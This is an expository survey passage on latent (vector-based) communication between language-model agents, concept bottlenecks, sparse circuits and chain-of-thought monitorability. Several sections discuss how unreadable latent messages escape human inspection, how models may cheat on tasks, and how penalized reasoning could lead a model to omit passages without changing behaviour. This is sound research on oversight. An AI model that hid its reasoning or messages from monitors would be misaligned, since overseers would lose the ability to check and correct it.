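Agents in a workflow usually exchange text, so people can read what passes between them. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text as an interface between models, lists text's high running cost and the information lost when a model turns its internal state into words. Researchers have therefore begun to connect language models through vectors taken from inside them, called latent messages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that a third party can no longer read these messages. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy and time models lose by communicating in words.

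### Capacity and useful information

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens outputs one of them at each step, so a token carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. A KV cache is larger still, because it holds keys and values for every layer. The small model used in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) stores 14,336 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the cache of a 1,000-token document takes up about 29 megabytes, while the tokens themselves take up about two kilobytes.

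These figures describe how much a message can hold, not how much of it is useful. A model computes its cache from the text it has read. If X is that text, C is the cache and A is the answer to a question, then

I(C; A) ≤ I(X; A),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A sender that forwards the whole text therefore loses nothing that was in it, although the receiver has to read it again and may be worse at working out the answer.

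Words lose information when the sender has to choose what to write. Suppose an agent reads a forty-page lease and writes a three-sentence summary before anyone has asked a question. If someone later asks how much notice the tenant must give, the summary may not include the answer, but the cache the agent built while reading might. Words can also hide uncertainty. A sender that gives "March" a probability of 55% and "May" 45% will often write "March" without mentioning "May", although it can express that doubt in a sentence if it has learned to.

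Much of the capacity of latent messages seems to go unused. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports compressing such messages 128-fold with little change in average accuracy. According to *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, most of the representation space in a four-agent system is effectively unused.

How much a receiving model needs from the sender depends on what it already has. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed parts of a cache between two copies of one model. When the receiver could also read the question, it reached 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics problems with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When it could not read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

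### One model's cache inside another

The simplest exchange is between copies of the same model, because they produce keys and values in the same form. Zou, Yang and colleagues built a system of this kind, LatentMAS, in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The first agent reads the problem. Instead of choosing words, it feeds the internal state from its last layer back in as its next input, and repeats this for a set number of steps.
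2. The program copies the agent's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own.
3. The next agent attends to them as if it had processed those steps itself. The last agent writes the answer in words.

The attention step is nearly the same, but each weighted average now includes the sender's values as well as the receiver's own. The receiver can attend to any position in the sender's cache without either model generating text.

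Zou and colleagues reported that teams of agents exchanging latent messages were more accurate than text-based teams, by an average of 2.8% across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and coding. In their tests, the latent teams also generated far fewer tokens and ran much faster. But *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that removing the transfer between agents gave similar or better results in mathematics and science. On coding tasks, latent messages improved results over a single agent's, but text messages improved them substantially more.

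### Translators between different models

Two different models may have different numbers of layers and vectors of different lengths, and the same numbers may mean different things in each. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a network, called an adapter, to translate. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, explain how it works. Both models read the same prompt, and at each position the adapter combines their caches into a correction,

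R′ = R + g α Δ,

where R is the receiver's original keys or values and Δ is the correction. The adapter also computes a weight α for each attention head, and g is a switch that turns the correction on or off for a whole layer. Because it matches positions one by one, C2C requires both models to read the same text. The adapter is also bulky, taking up 956 megabytes for two models with 1.1 billion weights between them.

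Rossi and colleagues shrank the adapter by passing keys and values together through a narrow layer. A 39-megabyte version averaged 31.9% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 29.1% for C2C. They also built a version that condenses the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary, so the two models can read different texts. They tested it on questions that depend on only two of ten paragraphs. Two copies of a small model each received five of the paragraphs, including one of the two needed to answer the question.

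| What the receiver has | Exactly right | Time to finish the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 104 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 117 ms |
| Its own five and a message of up to 50 tokens | 18.8% | 342 ms |
| Its own five and a message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 502 ms |
| Its own five and a latent summary | 25.3% | 94 ms |

The latent summary was more than five times as fast as the longer text message, but a receiver that read all ten paragraphs itself was nearly as fast as the latent system. Writing a message one token at a time causes the delay, so forwarding existing text avoids it. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because Rossi and colleagues trained the adapter on questions from the same collection, while the text messages went to an unmodified model.

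Chen and colleagues call their method dense latent communication. They first train the adapter to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then train it to help the receiver produce correct answers. They tested six pairings of three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When the 8-billion-weight model sent to the 4-billion one, the receiver solved 81.6% of competition mathematics problems from the cache alone, without seeing the question, compared with 63.2% when it had the question and a text message. Dense communication needed about a fifth of the estimated computation that text did. C2C used less computation than dense communication but was much less accurate.

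The advantage of latent messages over text was less consistent on tests the adapter had not been trained for. When both models saw the question, latent messages did better on one such test in all six pairings, but text did better on another in all six and on medical exam questions in five.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had two agents read documents before the question was known, and a third agent then had to answer it. With the 8-billion-weight model as sender and the 4-billion one as receiver, 56.0% of the answers were exactly right when the senders passed on caches and 23.8% when they passed on text. The text messages were the complete documents, so missing information can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is that the researchers trained the latent interface on this task.

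### Does it matter whose cache arrives?

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used the information in a message. An adapter might improve the receiver whatever the sender computed, or any cache of the right form might put the receiver in a useful state. In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by exchanging the caches between questions. Their main measure is

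τ = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another question's cache.

Both conditions use the same receiver, questions and set of caches, and differ only in which cache is paired with which question. A positive τ therefore means that the receiver benefits from information about the particular question.

The first test used facts that only the sender knew. The sender read a list of four invented pairs, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. With the LatentMAS cache from the correct list, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list of the same form that lacked the answer, accuracy was 23–25%, about what guessing would give.

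A cache from another question lowered accuracy to 11%, well below guessing. In about 64% of cases, the receiver gave the answer that the wrong list implied, so it was clearly using the message. Four other models showed the same pattern, although Mistral-Nemo reached only 84–86% accuracy with the right cache. The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B when short paragraphs replaced the lists.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the exchange made almost no difference.

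| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's cache | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 90.8% | 89.2% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exams | 75.2% | 74.8% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.0% | −0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo, school mathematics | 79.2% | 80.3% | −1.1 |

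Cheng and colleagues set a limit of 2.8 points in advance because that was LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, the results were precise enough to show that the true difference was less than 2.8 points in either direction. With Mistral-Nemo, they found no advantage from the right cache, but the data did not show that the difference was within that limit.

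Replacing the caches with random numbers in these tests reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the receiver was not ignoring them. On the medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Comparing a system with and without a working cache can therefore show a large effect that has little to do with what the sender computed about the question. Part of that effect may come from the zeros disrupting the receiver, which never gets such a cache in normal use.

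Cheng and colleagues also ran the private-facts test on C2C and on KVComm, which passes on only some of the cache's layers (11 of 36 in this test).

| System | Right cache | Irrelevant facts | Another question's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| KVComm | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| C2C | 23% | 21% | 23% |

KVComm transmitted a little of the private information, and C2C transmitted none that the test could detect. C2C's result is less surprising because its designers built it for models that read the same text, but it still shows that a channel with enormous capacity can fail to deliver four short facts.

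The audit measures what a cache transmits and doesn't compare latent messages with text. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy was close to 100% when they put the private facts directly into the receiver's prompt, but they did this only to check that the receiver could do the task, and they didn't have the sender write a message.

### When the right message matters

A smaller audit from July 2026 had already suggested that total accuracy can hide opposite effects. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split the effect of adding a LatentMAS message into two parts: the effect of receiving a message about some other question, and the additional effect of receiving the right one. On school mathematics, the total for Qwen3-4B was

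−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 points.

Receiving a message hurt the model, but the right content helped it, and the two effects nearly cancelled, so the system seemed to make almost no difference. For Qwen3-8B, receiving a message helped and the right content hurt. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B gained 15.00 points, and it still gained 8.33 when the message was about a different problem.

Zhang and Emu also let the receiver produce its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, similar to the earlier finding that a single agent with the same budget often matches a team. But on competition mathematics, the sender's message gave Qwen3-8B an extra 10 points. These tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, so their figures are much less reliable than those from August.

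Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, found the same weakness in their own tests of C2C and LatentMAS. Across five combinations of method and benchmark, replacing the message with one from an unrelated question changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points, even where communication had added 15.44 points. Replacing C2C's sender with stronger models, whose own accuracy was up to 29.85 points higher, raised the whole system's accuracy by only 3.54 points.

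Draft-KV addresses this by sending a different part of the cache. C2C sends what the sender computed while reading the question. In Draft-KV, the sender writes a draft answer and sends only the keys and values from that draft. A small adapter translates them, and the receiver attends to them in a separate step while keeping its own cache. In three training stages, the receiver learns to reproduce a text from the latent message alone, then to answer questions with the help of drafts, and finally to keep its answers from getting worse when a message belongs to another question.

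This time, matching the message to the question mattered a great deal. On a revised version of the MMLU exam questions, a receiver with half a billion weights scored 37.5% alone, 78.0% with messages from Qwen3-8B, and 36.4% when those messages came from other questions. When Wu and colleagues used a smaller sender and sent the cache of the question instead of the draft, almost all the benefit of the matching message disappeared.

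### The same draft in words and vectors

Wu and colleagues also sent Draft-KV's draft as text, which comes close to the test that would settle how much performance is lost when the interface is readable. When both models saw the question, the latent version did better than text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by 5.85 points on average. At least some of that loss comes from the receiver and not from the words. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, text was behind by an average of 8.1 points when the receiver had half a billion weights, and by 2.1 points when it had 4 billion. The smaller receiver seems to have made poor use of text that a more capable model could use.

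Training also put text at a disadvantage. The adapter was trained on thousands of examples to present drafts to that particular receiver, and its last stage of training used science questions of the kind found in two of the five tests. The receiver had no comparable training on written drafts. A fairer comparison would provide it, using the same examples and about as many adjustable weights. Draft-KV also loses much of the usual speed advantage, because the sender has to write the draft before it can send anything.

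Wenzel (2026) set out to show in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* that models can communicate more through vectors than through text, but concluded that the evidence did not support this claim. He used sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks behind RouterInterp, to compare a model's state before and after passing through text. Text destroyed 88% of the features and replaced them with different ones. A simple classifier identified the concept in a message 99.4% of the time from the sparse features, but only 80.4% from text.

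Yet in tasks that involved recognising concepts across languages, latent messages performed only as well as text, and adding latent features to a text message gave no benefit. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely described surface form, such as wording, and were not needed for the task. This is direct evidence that losing a lot of internal detail need not lower performance, but it comes from a narrow set of tasks, and Wenzel called for tests with more complex concepts.

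The experiments support a weaker claim than the capacity figures suggest. Latent messages save time when the sender would otherwise write a long message, and they can preserve details that a summary would drop. On problems that the receiver can already solve, the claimed gains in accuracy often don't depend on what the sender computed. No result here shows the growing penalty that would support Ngo's prediction, but most of these models were small and most of the tasks were easy to put into words.

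### Vectors arranged like sentences

Drexler has proposed a compromise between text and raw internal states, which he calls quasilinguistic neural representations. These would keep the structure of language but replace its words with vectors. A message or a stored piece of knowledge would be a graph in which each node carries a learned vector and the links between nodes serve as grammar.

For the lease, one point might represent the tenant, another the landlord and a third the duty to give notice, with links showing who owes it to whom. The vector at the third point could include details a short phrase would miss, such as how the duty changes if the rent is late. Many agents could share a large store of such graphs and find relevant entries by comparing vectors. The agents would then not need to keep all their knowledge in their weights, and people could correct a single entry without retraining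 a model.

The vocabulary of these representations would come from training rather than human design. Drexler expected that people could often translate them roughly into words. In the worst plausible case, he thought, people could identify the topic of an expression but not what it meant. His proposal outlines a research direction and includes no experiments measuring how readable such graphs would be.

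The meanings of the vectors may also drift. A word in a contract keeps roughly the same meaning because many people use it and can object when someone uses it differently, whereas a vector's meaning depends only on the models that write and read it. If developers retrain those models together, the vector once labelled "notice" can come to include something else, such as how likely the tenant is to leave, while the models still work perfectly. The graph would look the same, and people would keep reading it with an outdated translation. Developers could freeze the vectors or regularly check them against written examples, but both would limit what the models can learn to express.

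Another objection is that if people force a system to store its knowledge in simple, understandable graphs, training can put whatever does not fit into the networks that read and write them. Drexler replied that designers influence where knowledge ends up, because they decide what information and how much capacity each part has. His reply is plausible for detailed facts, which a small network has no room to memorise, but less reassuring for skills and judgements, which he expected to remain partly in opaque networks.

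### What else text provides

Text is practical because almost any model can use it. Deng and colleagues call it the only representation that all models share. A translator, by contrast, works for only one sender and one receiver. Connecting n different models in both directions takes n(n − 1) translators, so ten models need 90, and adding an eleventh takes 20 more.

Deng and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one adapter that lets a receiver read from a shared pool of caches. They hid a fact from the receiver and placed it in one of the pool's four caches. The receiver answered 18% of the questions correctly without help and 55% with caches from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. With caches from a version tuned for programming, it answered only 13% correctly, although the two models' caches had a cosine similarity above 99%. Caches from an unrelated model family did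 not work at all. Chen and colleagues' trained adapters connected models from different families, but when the receiver was not given the question, the adapters outperformed text on only the kinds of tests used in training.

Latent interfaces make parts harder to replace. Gou and colleagues could swap in a stronger reasoner only because their modules exchanged text. With a latent interface, developers who update one model may have to retrain and retest every adapter attached to it. This matters less to a company that runs many copies of one model and updates them all at once.

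Developers can also log text messages for an engineer, an auditor or a customer to read months later. If text is the only connection between two models, the log contains everything that passed between them, though it may not show how the sender reached its conclusions. Developers can store latent messages too, but they need other tools to interpret them.

Logging a written summary alongside the vectors would not fully solve this problem, because the receiver would act on the vectors and the summary could omit the detail that changed the outcome. The object lists that driving systems produce on the side have the same weakness. The first stage of Draft-KV's training suggests a better check, since the receiver learns to turn a latent message back into the text it represents. Wu and colleagues used this only to make the messages usable, and someone would still have to test whether the recovered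 text includes everything that affects the receiver's answer.

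## What does it cost to make a network's inner steps readable?

When two language models exchange vectors, people can insert a log or a translator between them. The steps inside a single network have no such visible gap between them. To read those steps, people can build an interface into the network before training, or train it without one and try to decode its internal state afterwards.

### Deciding from named concepts

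A concept bottleneck forces a network to predict named concepts first and then decide from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and f turns those scores into an answer. For a photograph of a bird, g scores 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and f works out the species from the scores. If a person notices that the wing is brown and not black, they can change that score and see whether the answer changes.

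Koh and colleagues tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

| Training | Species wrong |
|---|---|
| Standard network without named concepts | 17.5% |
| f and g together | 19.9% |
| g first, then f on g's predictions | 24.3% |
| f and g separately, with f learning from the true concepts | 24.0% |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points at best and by more than six otherwise. On X-rays of arthritic knees, it did not increase the typical error, which was 0.418 grades with a bottleneck and 0.441 without one. Correcting two concepts reduced the bottleneck network's error to about 0.3. Radiologists already grade knees by the ten concepts in that test, such as bone spurs, so people knew the right intermediate steps before anyone trained a network.

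### Scores that mean more than their names

These figures understate the cost if the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme case. A network has to tell odd digits from even ones, but its only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The data contain no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts is always "no", which is useless for the task. But the network produces graded scores, and a 9 may score slightly higher on "this is a 4" than a 0 does. The second stage can learn from such differences which digits are odd.

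*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer y, c is the list of yes-or-no concepts and ĉ is the list of graded scores. If odd and even digits are equally common, the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. If the graded scores remove all of it, the leakage is one bit, which is the whole answer.

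Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't always help. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up their bird data by majority vote, so if most crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network can then do well on concepts by recognising the species and reporting its typical attributes, including the colour of legs that a branch hides. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match what annotators recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time. The best classifier given only the annotators' labels named the right species 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models on the same birds commonly exceed 70%.

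To find where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, then measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the scores. When the scores could depend on the whole photograph, the classifier was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and to 16% with patches 9 pixels wide, although the smallest patches also made the concept scores much less accurate.

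Small patches still didn't guarantee that a score reflected the right part of the bird. When every bird of a species had the same labels, the network often scored wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the easiest part to recognise a species by. In concept embedding models, a variant that keeps extra vectors behind each score, blurring the relevant body part lowered its concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone who looks at the beak and corrects the "curved beak" score may therefore be changing a number that the second stage uses as general evidence about the species.

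The fall from 72% to 43% also reflects limits in the concept data, not just the effect of making the steps readable. A single paid annotator labelled each photograph, and the 112 attributes leave out much of what a birdwatcher can see, so a better list of concepts should recover some of the loss. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when the list is incomplete, but they want researchers to identify it before crediting the concepts with the accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also distinguishes a score that reveals other concepts from one that reveals the answer.

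*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with written captions. A frozen model describes the image, and a separate classifier uses the description to classify it. Because the describer never trains with the classifier, it can't learn to hide answers in its wording, as Gou and colleagues' describer began to do.

### Language models with a concept layer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to language models that classify text. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each class, and a smaller model scored how closely each text matched them. Across four collections of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of that of ordinary fine-tuned models and was slightly higher on two.

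That result depends on a correction that raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average. Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. Suppose a customer praises the food, complains about slow service and gives a good rating overall. If "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews, its score becomes zero, even though the complaint is in the text. As with the birds, the scores used for training contain part of the answer, so the small loss in accuracy doesn't show that scores based only on the text would do as well.

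In August 2026 the company Guide Labs applied the idea to general text generation with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. The model's score for each possible output token y is a sum,

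k·W<sub>y</sub> + u·W<sub>y</sub> + ε·W<sub>y</sub>,

where k comes from the named concepts, u from further concepts that the model learned without names, ε is whatever remains, and W<sub>y</sub> is the list of output weights for that token. People can see exactly how much each named concept added to a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress it.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and design. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test on smaller models, training matched families with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of compute. They concluded that the layer has a small effect on performance that stays fixed as compute grows.

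The direction is plausible, since the concept layer takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The fitted curves are less convincing. For ordinary next-word models, they put the lowest reachable loss at 1.19 with the concept layer and 1.86 without it, which would mean that readability eventually makes a model better. More likely, the huge concept layer handicaps the smallest models and makes the curve look too steep. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the slopes.

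The name "bottleneck" is also too strong, because information can bypass the named concepts through u and ε. One of the company's readability measures is the share of a token's score that comes from the concept layer, including the unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 3 to a token's score, unnamed concepts (u) 5 and ε 2, the measure would be 80%, although only 30% came from concepts with names. Steerling-8B is good evidence that developers can add a partly readable interface to a language model without giving up much, but nobody has shown that such a model could work through named concepts alone.

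### Removing connections until people can trace them

Concept layers make one step readable but leave the calculation behind it opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the calculation simple enough to follow. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Brain-Inspired Modular Training also reduces the number of connections but sets no fixed limit on how many remain.

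The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do each one. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted equally well overall.

For example, a Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. One neuron in the sparse model responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark, and copies the second as a value to the place where the string ends. The whole circuit has nine connections.

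A second circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. Because the explanation predicted a failure that wasn't already known, the result supports it much more strongly than plausibility alone would.

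Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect models of this kind to match the most capable models. They also spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Nearly a year later, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presented another sparse model for this kind of research, with five layers and trained on simple stories.

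### Small circuits can mislead

Drori repeated the experiment in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But he also ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since the search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, the circuits it finds for learned tasks may also misdescribe how the model does them.

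In another test, the full model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. It was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori had searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the circuits used that shortcut and were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs, so they couldn't have been how the full model chose. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training, but the 16-fold reduction relied on a similar search.

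In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in ordinary text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted a rule only if it also worked on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
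|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't explain what a weight does when it matters. Sparsity has helped less in image models. In one comparison, circuits in sparse image models had about 2.5 times fewer connections than circuits in dense ones, but the sparse models' individual neurons were no easier to interpret.

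### The price of thinking aloud

Most current language models already have a partly readable interface, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Each step receives the tokens written so far and can also draw on the KV cache. But information in the cache can only move up through the layers, so a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must go through a written token. This makes it useful for a model to write out the important steps of a hard problem.

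OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task or relied on a hint. Across 13 evaluations, observers who read the model's reasoning did far better in almost every setting than those who saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Larger models may be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability, because they can do more of the work internally before writing each token.

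A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and reaches about the same ability. OpenAI calls the extra computation the monitorability tax. For example, if the large model uses 4 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens, it uses 4,000 units. If the small model uses 1 unit per token and writes 6,000 tokens, it uses 6,000 units, so the tax is 50%. OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of ability, because the large model would have given slightly better answers with the same 6,000 units. Neither version of the tax includes the longer wait. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

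Asking follow-up questions is a way to get more text with less compute. When OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the models' reasoning before they replied helped the observer more than the replies did.

A model's reasoning also has to stay readable through training. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in monitorability in two of its large reinforcement-learning runs. Much larger runs could still cause one, and limits on the length of reasoning would push models to write less. OpenAI thinks the reasoning is informative partly because training rewards the final answer and doesn't penalize what a model writes on the way to it. If developers did penalize certain passages, a model could learn to leave them out without changing what it does. Developers may therefore have to tolerate some unwelcome passages to keep the reasoning informative.

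### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model avoids writing out most of its reasoning by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, as in LatentMAS. A model called Coconut learns to do this by starting with written reasoning and replacing the written steps with internal ones, one after another. CODI, a related model, learns alongside a version that writes its steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) compared the methods using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and gave both latent models six internal steps.

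| How the model reasons | School mathematics: accuracy, tokens | Logic puzzles: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 41.6%, 31.0 | 74.2%, 51.6 |
| Coconut | 33.1%, 9.2 | 98.0%, 15.5 |
| CODI | 42.2%, 12.3 | 81.6%, 18.2 |
| Answers immediately | 16.8%, 3.2 | 76.0%, 9.5 |

In mathematics, CODI matched written reasoning with well under half the tokens, while Coconut scored 8.5 points lower. Coconut led on the logic puzzles, but its lead probably came from training rather than extra thinking at the time of use, because the latent models could give the same answers to logic problems without any internal steps. Writing out the steps didn't help on those puzzles either, so they provide little evidence about how much performance is lost by keeping reasoning readable.

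Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read the internal steps by finding the tokens that each state most resembled. In one question, the model had to work out how long it takes to solve three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The decoded states included all three expected intermediate results, 30, 40 and 70. The researchers recovered an expected solution in 71–93% of cases when the model's answer was right, but in only 24–36% when it was wrong.

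The low figure isn't surprising, because a model that gets the answer wrong often hasn't followed a correct solution. But the method searches for known solutions, so it can't easily reveal what the model did instead, which is what someone investigating a mistake needs to know. Both latent models also learned from written steps, and a model that developed internal reasoning through rewards alone might not follow a textbook solution so closely.

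### Leaving the interface free and translating it

Concept labels, sparse weights and longer reasoning would be unnecessary if people could read a network well enough from outside. Some researchers argue that the best places to look are the network's internal interfaces. Two parts that work together need a consistent format so that the receiving part can use what it gets. For a new part, adopting an existing format is usually easier than establishing another. Someone who works out the format can read every message in it, just as learning a programming language makes many programs readable. Editing a message should also have fewer side effects than editing weights, because the message exists to carry information from one part to another.

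This assumes that the network has clear interfaces. Software shaped by years of optimization often doesn't seem to have them. The database program MySQL has a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every search. Its programmers have repeatedly reused whatever variable was at hand, and gradient descent is even less likely to produce tidy structure. Defenders of the argument point out that comments divide this function into five phases and that each condition uses only a handful of the variables. But the comments exist because people had to maintain the code. In the earlier experiments on trained networks, some functions separated cleanly and others didn't.

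Researchers who translate a network's internal states also have to show that the network uses the information they find. Madsen and colleagues object that probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of an internal state, don't show this. Saha and colleagues had also found signals that their networks carried but didn't depend on. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, probes on a standard network got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. This comparison somewhat overstates the bottleneck models' advantage, because recognising the species was enough to get those labels right.

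Two methods try to obtain traceable parts from a finished dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators, called bridges, between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close with the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the second model and approximate a matrix of weights as a product,

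W ≈ AB,

where most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small path that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off separately. This needed less than 1% of the data that comparable methods use to train a replacement, and it worked on a single matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, and had to retrain the remaining values because the small errors added up. The method removes most of the cost of sparse training, but people still have to work out what each path does.

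Language models can take over part of that work by writing the descriptions, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had one do for single weights. But a fluent description can be wrong or leave out something important. In Pythia-70m, 12.0% of the sampled weights had a rule that worked on the text the language model had used to write it, 5.0% had one that also worked on a separate text, and 0.4% had one that passed the strictest test, on ten further samples. A developer therefore has to check each description against the network's behaviour, for example by changing the part it supposedly describes and testing whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

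## Do module boundaries make AI systems safer?

A hospital might use a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One module could extract facts from each patient's record, another could estimate the risk, and a third could decide whether to treat. Engineers hope such a division will let them test the parts separately, keep a fault in one part from spreading, limit what each part or user can access, and remove a part that does harm. Each of these safety benefits requires something different of the module boundaries.

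### What each benefit requires

To test a module separately, people need to be able to state its job, and the test inputs have to resemble what the module will receive in use. Engineers can check the risk module on patients whose outcomes they know, but the results may not hold once an update to the first module changes how it reports blood pressure. Reliable parts also don't guarantee a reliable whole. If a system needs all n of its modules to work, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the whole works with probability

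p<sup>n</sup>.

Twenty modules that are each right 99% of the time give a system that is right about 82% of the time. They also form 190 pairs, and tests of single modules miss any problem that appears only when two of them interact.

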